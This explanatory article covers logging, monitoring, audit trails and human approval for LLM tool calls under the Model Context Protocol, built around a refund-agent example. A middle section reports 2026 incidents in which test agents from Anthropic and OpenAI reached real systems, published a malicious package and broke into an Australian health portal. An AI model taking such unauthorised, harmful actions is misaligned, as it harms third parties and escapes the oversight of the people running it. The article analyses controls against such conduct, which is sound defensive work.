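# Observability and approval workflows for LLM function calls: what native protocol support provides

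## What happens between a model's request to use a tool and the action?

A large language model produces text, so developers give it tools to look up an order, send an email or move money. Tools are functions in ordinary software, each with a name, a description and a list of arguments. A request in the model's output to use a tool is called a *tool call* (or *function call*). A program outside the model reads the request and runs the function. Observability and approval workflows both concern what happens between the request and the action. Observability is the ability to work out from recorded data what a system did and why. An approval workflow makes a tool call wait until someone, usually a person, allows or refuses it.

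The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol for connecting the application around a model to the programs that offer the model tools. The current revision is dated 28 July 2026, and the project's blog lists 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next.

Whatever the protocol, the model does not run tools itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the developer specifies the available operations and the model's output determines when and how to call them, but "the model never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's *Function calling* describes essentially the same flow, in which the application sends the model a prompt and the available tools, receives a tool call, runs the code and sends the output back so that the model can finish its answer. Ordinary software therefore always handles the request before any action occurs, and that software can record the call or hold it.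 The software is not always the developer's own. Some tools run in the developer's application, but Anthropic's server tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's machines.

### The path of one refund

For example, an online shop might use a language model in a chat application as its support agent. One of the agent's tools is `refund_order`. A customer writes that order A-1041 arrived broken and asks for a refund of 180.00.

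MCP divides the software into three roles. The *host* is the application that runs the model, talks to the user and decides which tool calls go ahead. Here it is the shop's support application. The *client* is a connector inside the host, which creates one for each server it uses. The *server* is the program that offers the tools and runs them, in this case a small program that sits in front of the shop's payment service. MCP's documents refer to the user's consent, but the user in this chat is the customer, who would receive the money, so an employee of the shop has to approve the refund.

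The host and server can limit which tools a model has before it requests a call. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, the server returns its tool definitions, and the host passes them to the model. If the host leaves out `refund_order`, the model has no refund tool to call. The server can also withhold the definition from a client without permission to make refunds, because the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* allows the list to vary with the caller's credentials.

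Using the tool's definition, the model answers the customer's message with a structured request that contains the tool's name, the order number and the amount. This request is only output, so if the host discards it, no refund is issued.

The host is the best place to catch a mistake. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) assigns it the security policies, the consent requirements and the user's authorization decisions, and keeps the full conversation there. A program or an employee can compare the proposed refund with the customer's message and find that the model has entered 180.00 when the customer complained about one broken cup out of six. The call can still be stopped without consequences, since no message has left the application. But the host has no information about how the tool works beyond the server's description and perhaps some *tool annotations*, labels such as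 "read-only" or "destructive", which clients must treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. An employee who approves the refund is therefore approving only a tool name and two values, and the server determines what is done with them.

If the host lets the call through, the client writes it out as a message:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
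    "name": "refund_order",
    "arguments": {
      "order_id": "A-1041",
      "amount": 180.00
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "shop-support",
        "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
        "elicitation": {}
      }
    }
  }
}
```

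The envelope follows JSON-RPC 2.0, a general convention for calling functions in another program. The `id` pairs the reply with the request. No two pending requests may share an `id`, but the client may reuse it later, so it cannot serve as a permanent reference for the refund. The `_meta` block holds facts about the request. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires the protocol version and the client's capabilities on every request and recommends including the client's name. The `elicitation` entry declares that this client can put a server's question to the user. A server must reject a request that lacks a required field. The sample call in the release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026) has only the client's name in `_meta`, presumably to save space, so a builder who copied it would get an error from any server that follows the rules.

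The message has no place for the customer's complaint or the model's reasons, and it doesn't indicate to the server whether an employee agreed to the refund.

Over HTTP, a *gateway* may sit between client and server and inspect, record or block messages. The message's headers repeat the method and the tool's name, so the gateway can identify calls to `refund_order` without reading the body. A tool's author can also have the client copy chosen arguments into headers, but only strings, integers and booleans. The order number can be copied this way, but an amount with decimals can't, so a gateway that blocks refunds above 100.00 has to read the body unless the tool's author expresses the amount in cents.

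The server receives the arguments but not the conversation, because MCP's designers intended servers to get only the context they need and not to be able to see into one another. This protects the customer's privacy but limits what the server can check. It can find out whether order A-1041 exists, whether the shop has already refunded it, whether 180.00 exceeds what the customer paid and whether the credentials on the request permit refunds, but not whether the customer asked for money. Earlier traffic on the same connection doesn't help, because since the July 2026 revision every MCP request stands alone, and servers must not rely on previous requests to establish who the client is. The client's name in `_meta` doesn't help either, because the client supplies it, the protocol does not verify it, and MCP advises against using it for security decisions.

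The server can still stop the refund. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires it to validate all inputs and apply access controls, and if the refund fails a check, the server can return an error result. MCP recommends that clients pass these errors to the model so it can correct itself and retry. A refused refund of 180.00 may therefore be followed a second later by a request for 150.00, which is a new call and needs its own decision. The refusal also arrives with `resultType` set to `complete`, and only a separate field, `isError`, marks it as a failure. A log that records `resultType` but not `isError` will therefore show a refused refund as completed.

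MCP covers communication only as far as the server. To issue the refund, the server sends the payment service an ordinary request, authenticated with the shop's key. The request includes an amount and a reference to the original payment, and it need not show that a language model was involved. The service can refuse for its own reasons, for instance because the refund exceeds the payment. Once the service accepts, the shop can no longer stop the refund and can only try to recover the money.

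The server then reports a refund of 180.00 on order A-1041 to the client, which passes the result to the host. The host adds it to the conversation, and the model tells the customer. The host can check the result or withhold it from the model, which affects what the model does next but doesn't reverse the refund. The result is also only the server's report of what happened. If the client stops waiting after thirty seconds and the payment service accepts the refund a second later, the host records a failure even though the money has left the shop's account.

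### Logging, monitoring, audit trail and approval

People use these words loosely, often as if a system that had one of them had the rest.

*Logging* means writing down events as they occur. *Monitoring* means examining the records during a run, or soon after it, in order to raise an alarm or stop the run. An *audit trail* is a complete, ordered and protected record of who did what, on whose authority and with what result. An *approval step* is a point at which a tool call waits for a decision to allow or refuse it. (MCP's own documents add to the confusion. In an older guide, the Model Context Protocol project uses "logging" for a feature by which servers send diagnostic messages to clients, which is much narrower than keeping a record of tool calls.)

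Suppose the shop's server adds a line to a file for every refund. One night a faulty prompt leads the agent to refund forty orders twice. The file records all eighty refunds accurately, but nobody opens it until the accountant asks questions at the end of the month. The shop had logging but no monitoring. A rule that alerts an engineer after ten refunds in an hour would add monitoring, and it would have prevented most of the damage. The shop would still have no audit trail, because each line gives the order and amount but not which employee, if any, approved the refund, and anyone with access to the machine can edit the file.

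Evidence of approval can be lost just as easily. Suppose an employee reads the proposed refund in the host's dialog and clicks "Allow", and the host sends the call and closes the dialog. If the host stores nothing, the only evidence left is the message above, which is identical to the one a host would send if nobody had looked. When the customer's bank disputes the refund six weeks later, the shop cannot show that anyone approved it. Conversely, a shop can keep an audit trail with names, times and protection against later changes for a refund of 1,800.00 that no employee had the chance to refuse.

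### What a protocol can settle, and in which words

A protocol specifies the messages that programs exchange. MCP can require a version number in every request because the server can check for it and return an error the first time it is missing. The server can't check what the host shows an employee or keeps on disk, because that information isn't sent over the connection. A host with a careful approval dialog sends the same bytes as a host with none, so the server can't tell them apart.

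The Model Context Protocol project's draft page on tools repeats that the protocol does not mandate any particular way of involving the user. The overview of the November 2025 revision of the *Specification* states that MCP cannot enforce its principles of consent and safety at the protocol level. "Cannot" is perhaps a little strong, since a protocol could define a field for a signed approval and require servers to refuse calls without it. But none of the `_meta` fields that the current revision reserves for itself carries a person's decision, and even a signature would prove only that someone approved, not that the dialog showed them the right amount.

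For matters that never cross the connection, then, a specification can only give instructions to builders. MCP marks the strength of its instructions with capitalized words defined in BCP 14, a pair of internet standards documents (RFC 2119 and RFC 8174). MUST marks an absolute requirement, and software that doesn't meet it does not conform. SHOULD marks a recommendation that a builder may set aside for a good reason, after weighing the consequences, and the software still conforms. MAY marks something optional. In lower case, these words have their ordinary meanings.

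The Model Context Protocol recommends human approval of tool calls but does not formally require it. The overview of the November 2025 revision includes the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", and the project has kept it in its draft overview. However, both documents state that the key words have their special meaning only in capitals, and this "must" is in lower case. The page on tools says that there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can deny a tool call, and that clients SHOULD prompt for confirmation on sensitive operations. If the shop's support application pays every refund without asking anyone, it ignores strong advice but still conforms to the specification. Servers MUST validate inputs, so the server behind the application does not conform if it fails to check the order number.

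The protocol states that servers MUST validate inputs, just as clients MUST send a version number, but a client can't observe whether the server complies. Omitting the version number causes an immediate error, while a server that fails to check refund amounts may show no problem until a model requests a refund of 1,800.00 on an order that cost 180.00.

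## Why record and approve what agents do?

MCP requires neither a log nor an approval, but builders have four reasons to add them. Some actions do irreversible harm, so someone should be able to stop them first. Other harm grows until someone notices it. Afterwards people ask who was responsible, and in some cases the law requires a record or a person in charge. Two well-documented incidents from 2026 are much stronger evidence for alarms and narrow permissions than for approval steps.

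### Irreversible harm

If the shop's agent refunds 1,800.00 on an order that cost 180.00, the shop can ask the customer to return the difference, and may well get it. But nobody can recall an email, or a file that strangers have already downloaded. A record of such an action comes too late to prevent it, so the shop needs either an approval step before the call or permissions too narrow for the agent to make it.

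Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes harm of this kind. Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during capture-the-flag exercises, which are security tests in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden marker. Tarre (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. The test environment had a live connection because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other. In one incident, according to The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Claude Accessed Real Organizations During AI Security Testing*, the model Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which Python programmers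 download code. The package stayed there for about an hour, and removing it did not help anyone who had already installed it.

An approval step probably wouldn't have helped here, even though publishing code to a public repository is the sort of action for which a builder might require one. The approver would have had the same false information as the model, and someone who believes that a test has no internet connection would see a request to publish a malicious package as part of the exercise. Cutting the connection would have prevented all three incidents, regardless of what anyone believed.

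eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* notes that, for these tests, the testers had deliberately switched off the models' normal cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do. In a later assessment, Anthropic argues that the safeguards on its production models would have added a layer of defense. That seems plausible, and it is a reason not to treat the incidents as a prediction of how a shop's refund agent would behave.

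The same assessment reports a rerun of the Mythos 5 scenario with two newer models, this time in a real simulation. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates that Anthropic calls concerning. In every case, the model acted only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems because the environment was in fact simulated. In the original failure, the prompt described an isolated environment but nothing enforced the isolation, which shows builders that such a description gives no protection by itself.

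### Noticing in time

Anthropic had transcripts of its tests but searched them for incidents only after 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The earliest incident took place in April, as the programmer Willison (2026) noted on his blog, so it had been on record for more than eleven weeks before anyone found it.

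Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the three incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six that were part of them. A reviewer who read a thousand of those runs at random would have had roughly a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six. An alert triggered whenever a supposedly isolated test contacted an outside address could have caught the incidents the same day.

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website shows the same gap between recording and noticing, with a more exact timeline. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's statement. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state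 of Victoria. The agent was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them. It turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It then read internal files and wrote its own. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. Most of the dates below come from that article. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) gives 11 August for the discovery, and WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports the briefing.

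| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI finds the breach in a review of past runs | 53 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, see the email in a daily check | 84 |
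| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 95 |

OpenAI's records were good enough to reconstruct the breach, but for 53 days no alarm alerted anyone to check them. The company says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for urgent review. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that an alarm now goes off when a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this alarm had enabled OpenAI to tell the government of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. These are the company's own claims, though the one about New South Wales concerns a real event rather than a prediction.

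A better alarm at OpenAI would have shortened only the delay before discovery. Another 30 days passed between discovery and the email. In a comment published in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributed those 30 days to "validating and investigating the facts". The email then went unread for almost 36 hours. The portal's owner could also have raised an alarm, but government systems did not detect the intrusion. The official investigation was to examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

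Nobody could have prevented this breach by approving each call. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and a person who spent one second on each run would need almost 32 years for the first billion. The company could have held only suspicious requests for human approval, but a program would have had to identify them, and that program could also have sounded an alarm or blocked them.

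Narrower permissions would have worked better. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access in these research environments and gives the models stored copies of web pages instead. Permissions on the systems the agents tried to reach mattered as well. OpenAI's agents tried and failed to get around the access controls of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but at Victoria's health department they found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics.

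### Who was responsible

When a model makes a bad decision, investigators can ask it to explain, but its explanation may not match what happened. They therefore need a record made at the time of the action.

The Australian government set up a taskforce to examine, among other things, whether the breach was a crime. But the minister responsible for the portal said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI's technical briefing, twelve days after the email. The officials were relying on evidence from the company whose conduct they were investigating.

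OpenAI's account also changed. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said that a review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which appeared on 28 September, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, as reproduced by IT-Online. OpenAI may have learned more in between, and it had offered to give the agency supporting evidence. But checking which version is right requires the underlying record and some assurance that nobody has edited it.

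In the Anthropic case, even a perfect record of tool calls would show that a model contacted a real server, but not which company had agreed to disconnect the test environment or who had checked. That information belongs in a separate record of who configured the system and on whose authority.

An approval step can help assign responsibility even when it prevents nothing. If a shop employee approves a refund under her own name, the shop knows whom to ask about it. But the shop may also blame her for something she couldn't have known. If she saw only the tool's name, the order number and the amount, the shop can reasonably hold her responsible for the amount, but not for a server issuing the refund twice.

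### Legal duties

Australian law did not require OpenAI to report the breach. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged in parliament that notification was up to them, and that both would welcome a law. In November the government accepted all of its review's recommendations, which the prime minister said included mandatory reporting. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports, however, that the review asks officials to consider reporting deadlines but does not itself create a duty, and that the government plans to introduce its AI bill in 2027. Companies would still need good records and alarms to meet a reporting duty, since they can report only what they have noticed.

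The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires logs and human oversight only for "high-risk" AI systems. A system can count as high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. It can also count as high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. After an amendment in 2026, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products.

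Four relevant articles divide the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it professionally.

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use.
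- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. As far as is appropriate, they must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for logs under a deployer's control. It also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

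Six months would have been enough for both of the 2026 incidents, since the oldest records were at most four months old when someone looked. The duties are otherwise looser than a builder might expect. Article 12 doesn't mention tool calls, and it prescribes particular log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Article 14 doesn't generally require approval before each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exemptions for the police and border authorities. For other high-risk systems, an approval step is one way to provide oversight, and a trained person with a stop button may be another.

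An ordinary tool-using agent may fall outside all of this, because whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, not on whether it has tools or can act without supervision. The shop's refund agent will probably not be high-risk, since refunds for retail customers don't appear in Annex III. An agent that ranks job applicants probably will be, even if it is built on the same model. Within the listed areas, Article 6 exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts a system that profiles people. Under Article 25, a company that puts a general-purpose agent to a high-risk use can become the provider of a high-risk system, with the provider's duties.

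These articles would probably not have applied to OpenAI's internal model, for two separate reasons. Looking up health spending is not a listed use, and the Act excludes most research and testing done before a system reaches the market.

### The case against

A full record of an agent's run contains whatever the agent read. If OpenAI kept the complete transcript of the Medicare run, it has a second copy of the files that the agent should never have seen. The shop's records would hold customers' names, addresses and complaints in one place, where a thief could find them. Searching such records also raises privacy questions. Infobae reports that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and had found no similar cases on Australian sites. That is reassuring about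 the agents, but it also means that Anthropic held all those records and could search them. Builders can reduce the risk by removing sensitive values and deleting old entries, but this makes the record less complete.

Approvals take time. If the shop handles 300 refunds a day and an employee spends 40 seconds approving each, that adds up to three hours and twenty minutes a day, and every customer has to wait for the employee to get to their refund. People who approve hundreds of nearly identical requests may also stop reading them.

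Some builders therefore prefer *sandboxing*. They run the agent in an isolated environment that can reach only what they have allowed, and let it work without interruptions. The incidents of 2026 partly support this choice, since working isolation is the only measure that would have stopped both the Anthropic breaches and the Medicare breach. However, Anthropic's testers wrongly thought their environment was isolated, and nobody noticed for weeks. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox in July, in an attack that the evaluation organization METR later investigated. A sandbox also needs monitoring that alerts its owner when an agent gets out, because otherwise the owner may find out only from the people whose systems the agent reached.

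The shop also can't isolate its agent from the payment service, because paying refunds is the agent's job. It can limit the damage with a server rule that no refund may exceed what the customer paid. That rule blocks the refund of 1,800.00 immediately, without an employee's review. But it allows a refund of 180.00 for one broken cup out of six, because the server doesn't receive the complaint. A person or program has to catch that mistake in the host, by comparing the complaint with the amount before the host sends the call.

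## What does the Model Context Protocol record about a tool call?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) itself keeps no record of a tool call. Its page on tools lists a few things clients SHOULD do for security, and the last is "Log tool usage for audit purposes", which is unchanged from the November 2025 revision. The specification does not define what a log entry should contain, where the client should store it or for how long.

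The Model Context Protocol specification doesn't provide a way to retrieve past calls. Its overview lists the protocol's components as the base messages, versioning, message patterns, authorization, server features, client features and utilities, and none of them includes an archive of calls. The closest thing was `tasks/list`, a method in an experimental feature for long-running work, but the July 2026 revision removed it.

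The recommendation to log tool usage doesn't specify what an entry should contain. If the shop's support application writes "refund_order, 14:02" to a file, it has arguably logged tool usage, although the entry lacks the order number, the amount and the result. It is also unclear whether a refund that an employee refuses counts as usage. Only the host can record such a refusal, because no message leaves the host. The recommendation also applies only to clients, and the matching list of duties for servers doesn't mention a log, even though the server issues the refund.

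### The logging feature

MCP's own logging feature carries only a server's diagnostic messages. Under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), the server sends them to the client while it works on a request. If the payment service responded slowly, the shop's server might send this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "method": "notifications/message",
  "params": {
    "level": "warning",
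    "logger": "payments",
    "data": {
      "event": "payment service slow",
      "waited_ms": 8000
    }
  }
}
```

The `level` is one of eight severities taken from RFC 5424, an internet standard for system logs: debug, info, notice, warning, error, critical, alert and emergency. The `logger` names a part of the server, and `data` can hold any JSON value. The server's developer decides which events to report and how to describe them, so a server could issue a refund without sending any message, or send "refund complete" before contacting the payment service.

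The rules for these messages suit diagnostics better than audits. Clients MAY store the messages but don't have to. Servers SHOULD limit how many they send, so the record may be least complete when the server is busiest. The messages MUST NOT contain personal identifying information, so a server can't include the name of the employee who approved a refund. They also have no `id`, so a client that stores one has to record separately which request it belongs to.

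The July 2026 revision changed how clients turn these messages on. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, it removed `logging/setLevel`, the request clients used to set the minimum severity. A client now puts `io.modelcontextprotocol/logLevel` in the `_meta` block of each request, and the server MUST NOT send log messages for a request that lacks the field. If the shop's developers move to the new revision and forget the field, they will stop receiving the server's log messages without getting an error.

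The same revision deprecated the whole feature. New software SHOULD NOT adopt it, but the project will keep it in the specification for at least twelve months. It can be removed only from 28 July 2027, so the revision planned for 30 March 2027 should still include it.

The project suggests two replacements, neither of which is part of MCP. A server that runs as a local process can write to *standard error* (stderr), the text stream that programs use for diagnostics. For structured data, the project recommends OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording the steps of a task across several programs. According to the documentation for the MCP Python SDK, the project's library for Python developers, "Nothing in-protocol replaces" the old feature. The library already traces every message with OpenTelemetry by default, according to another page of the Python documentation.

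Van Gent (2026) gives the reasons in *SEP-2577*, one of the numbered proposals (SEPs) through which MCP changes. Van Gent argues that stderr and OpenTelemetry are mature, widely adopted and better suited to logging than a channel inside an application protocol, and claims that the message types and severity levels burden every client and server for little value. Van Gent considered making the feature an optional extension, but existing libraries would then have had to behave as if the feature did not exist whenever the extension was missing, and adding that behavior across several protocol versions would be complex and error-prone.

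This is convincing when one company runs both the host and the server, because its engineers can read both programs' output, but less so when another company runs the server. That server's stderr stays on the other company's machines, and its OpenTelemetry data goes wherever that company sends it. With the old feature, the client at least received whatever log messages the server sent. The proposal doesn't discuss this loss. It also said the messages would not change during the deprecation period, but a separate proposal, SEP-2575, removed `logging/setLevel` in the same revision.

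### Fields that help an auditor

Although MCP keeps no record, its messages contain several fields that are worth recording. This is the refund call again, as the client would send it over HTTP with the optional fields filled in:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
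Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: refund_order
Mcp-Param-Order: A-1041

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "refund_order",
    "arguments": {
      "order_id": "A-1041",
      "amount": 180.00
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "shop-support",
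        "version": "1.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
        "elicitation": {}
      },
      "traceparent": "00-7d1f4c02a9b84e6fb3305c9ae1d27f88-3c5e90b17ad2f846-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The `id` can be reused, and it isn't unique across clients, since two clients can each send a request numbered 7 at the same moment. But MCP also allows text as an `id`, so a developer can have the client generate a long random string for each request. The server must repeat that string in its response. Both programs' logs then contain the same unique reference.

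The `clientInfo` field names the host's software, and servers SHOULD return a matching `serverInfo` field with each result. Both are intended for display, logging and debugging. They can show, for instance, that all the faulty refunds came from version 2.3 of the server, if the programs report their versions truthfully. Neither field identifies the model, so if the shop switched `shop-support` to another model, the requests would look the same. The shop can add its own field to `_meta` to record the model, such as `com.example.shop/model`, as long as the prefix isn't reserved by MCP. Another company's server would probably ignore the field.

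The `traceparent` field connects the request to a larger task. Its longest part is an identifier that every program working on the task can record, and the shorter part after it identifies the step that sent the request. The related `tracestate` field holds data for particular tracing products, and `baggage` holds free-form name-value pairs, such as a support case number. SEP-414 added the conventions for all three fields to the July revision. The fields are optional, but a client that includes them must use the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) formats, which many existing tools can read.

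The `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers are mandatory over HTTP. The `Mcp-Param-Order` header appears only because the tool's author marked the order number in the tool's definition:

```json
"order_id": {
  "type": "string",
  "x-mcp-header": "Order"
}
```

A gateway can then log the order number along with the tool's name. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to compare the headers with the body and reject the request if they differ. Otherwise, according to SEP-2243, the proposal that introduced the headers, a malicious client could show the gateway one operation and have the server carry out another.

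If a client labels a refund as `get_order`, the gateway may still log a `get_order` call before the server's check rejects the request. The gateway therefore also needs to log the server's response, or its log will contain calls that never ran. It should also check the protocol version, because servers on older revisions don't compare headers with bodies.

Every program that handles the request in transit can read the headers, and many log them. Tool authors SHOULD NOT mark passwords or personal data in this way. An order number is probably safe to mark, but a customer's email address is not. Clients encode values with unusual characters in Base64, which makes them harder to search for, but anyone can decode them.

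The tool's author can make the server's response a more useful record by publishing an *output schema*, which describes the data the tool returns. The server must then return data that fits the schema. If the schema requires the payment service's refund number, an accountant can match each successful call to a payment. MCP has no standard field for the time of a request or response, so each program has to add the time from its own clock.

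### What an access token shows about the user

The `Authorization` header contains an access token, which usually proves that someone has allowed the client to use the server. The server can typically learn from the token, or from the service that issued it, which account the token belongs to, which application received it and which permissions it grants. HTTP implementations SHOULD follow MCP's authorization framework, but they can agree on their own method instead.

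Whether the account belongs to a person depends on how the shop set up the system. If an employee signs in and the support application uses a token issued for her, the server can record her account with each refund. If the application uses one token for everything, the server can record only that the request came from the application. The customer in the chat probably has no account on the refund server and doesn't appear in the record in either case.

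Even a personal token doesn't show that the employee saw this refund. The client can send the same token with every call until it expires, including calls the model requests while she is away. The server should log her account rather than the token, because anyone who can read a valid token in the log may be able to use it.

Servers that run as local processes are supposed to take their credentials from the environment (settings on the machine where they run) instead of using the framework. If the shop ran its refund server this way with a single key, every refund would appear to come from the same user.

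### What the stateless design costs an auditor

Before July 2026, a client and server began with a handshake, and over HTTP the server could assign a session identifier that the client repeated in later requests. The July revision removed both. The Model Context Protocol describes the stateless design as one of the features developers requested most, because any copy of a server can now answer any request without shared storage.

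Auditors gain something too, since they can read a request without first finding a handshake that another machine may have logged hours earlier.

But the protocol no longer groups calls that belong together. If the agent looks up an order, refunds it and emails the customer, a load balancer may send the three calls to three copies of the server, each with its own log. Even calls on one connection may be unrelated, since a client may mix requests from several conversations, and the server must not treat the connection as a conversation.

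The shop can group the calls with a shared trace identifier, or with what MCP calls an explicit *handle*. A tool named `open_case` could return the handle `case_5521`, and `refund_order` could require it as an argument. Any log that includes arguments would then show which calls belong to the case. But the model has to copy the handle from one call to the next, and if it copies the wrong one, the refund will appear under another customer's case. The server should check whether the employee may use a handle, but this check won't catch the mistake if she is allowed to use both.

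Repeated requests are a bigger problem. A server can respond to a call with `input_required` in order to ask the user a question, and the client then repeats the call with the answer under a new `id`. The client also needs a new `id` if the connection breaks before a response arrives, because the July revision removed the means of resuming a broken stream. One intended refund can therefore leave three entries in the server's log:

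```text
14:02:11  id=7  refund_order  A-1041  180.00  input_required
14:02:48  id=8  refund_order  A-1041  180.00  refund issued, connection lost
14:03:02  id=9  refund_order  A-1041  180.00  isError: already refunded
```

In the first entry, the server requested confirmation. The client sent the answer with request 8, and the payment service accepted the refund, but the connection broke before the server could report the acceptance. The client retried with request 9, which the server rejected because it had already refunded the order.

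The host's log is misleading because it shows no response to request 8 and an error for request 9. If the model receives only "error", it may tell the customer that the refund failed. The server couldn't have corrected this earlier because MCP requires it to treat the closed connection as a cancellation, and it MUST NOT send further messages about a cancelled request. It SHOULD also stop work as soon as practical, but it can't take back a payment that the payment service has accepted.

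Repeating a partial refund could be more expensive. If the agent had refunded 30.00 for one broken cup and the server had checked only that total refunds didn't exceed the original payment, both requests would have succeeded and the customer would have received 60.00. To prevent this, the builder has to make refund requests *idempotent*, meaning that repeating a request has no further effect.

The server can link requests 7 and 8 if it includes a `requestState` value in its question, because the client must return that value with the answer. MCP provides no such link between requests 8 and 9. An auditor who sees two identical refunds fourteen seconds apart can't tell from the messages alone whether the client resent a lost request or the agent generated a second refund call.

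According to the changelog, clients MUST re-issue a lost request as a new request with a new `id`. Read literally, this requires a client to repeat a refund that may already have gone through. The rule is probably meant only to stop a client that retries from reusing the old `id`, but a library that automatically retries lost calls could claim to be following the text.

For some time, auditors will also find both kinds of record in the same log. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, the client in the project's TypeScript library still performs the 2025 handshake by default. In those connections, the client's name and version appear only in the handshake, not in each call, so the shop has to record the handshake too.

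### Proposals for shared audit tools

SEP-1763, a proposal for *interceptors*, is the closest thing to an audit feature in development. An interceptor examines messages at fixed points, such as just before a tool call. A *validator* would pass or fail a message, and a *mutator* would change it, for instance by removing a customer's address. Companies already build gateways and proxies that do this, but those written for one system often don't work in another. According to the description of a talk at the MCP Dev Summit (2026), MCP lacks a standard way to apply these controls.

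The Model Context Protocol's *Interceptors Charter* established a working group in April 2026, with leaders from Bloomberg and Saxo Bank. It lists a sample interceptor for audit logging as in progress and an "audit mode" as something the group should define. The sample interceptor could save builders some work, but other programs could read its logs only if the group also agreed on a format. The charter excludes the internal details of hosts from the group's scope, so the group is unlikely to specify what an approval dialog should record.

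The proposal's status is unclear. MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026), a design document from an independent project building a similar component, reports that the original proposal closed on 22 April 2026 and that a refined version replaced it. In July, the Model Context Protocol's page for the working group still listed SEP-1763 as a draft.

MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) describes another open proposal, SEP-1766, under which servers would publish a digital fingerprint of every tool. An auditor could then check whether `refund_order` had changed after an employee approved its use and before it issued a faulty refund. As of 1 May, the Model Context Protocol project had not adopted this proposal either. Its draft changelog for the next revision lists only two small changes so far, and neither adds an audit record.

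### What an auditor can learn from the messages

In the following table, "required" means that the messages for a completed call must include the information, but not that anyone must keep it. "Optional" means that MCP defines a place for the information but lets builders leave it out, and "absent" means that MCP defines no place for it.

| Audit question | Status in MCP | What the builder can record |
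|---|---|---|
| Which tool did the client call? | Required | The tool's name in the request |
| Which arguments did it send? | Required if the tool needs any | The `arguments` field |
| What resulted? | Required, but only as the server's report | The response, including `isError`, and the payment service's own record |
| Who asked? | Optional | The account behind the access token, which may belong to an application |
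| Which program sent the request? | Optional | `clientInfo`, which nobody verifies |
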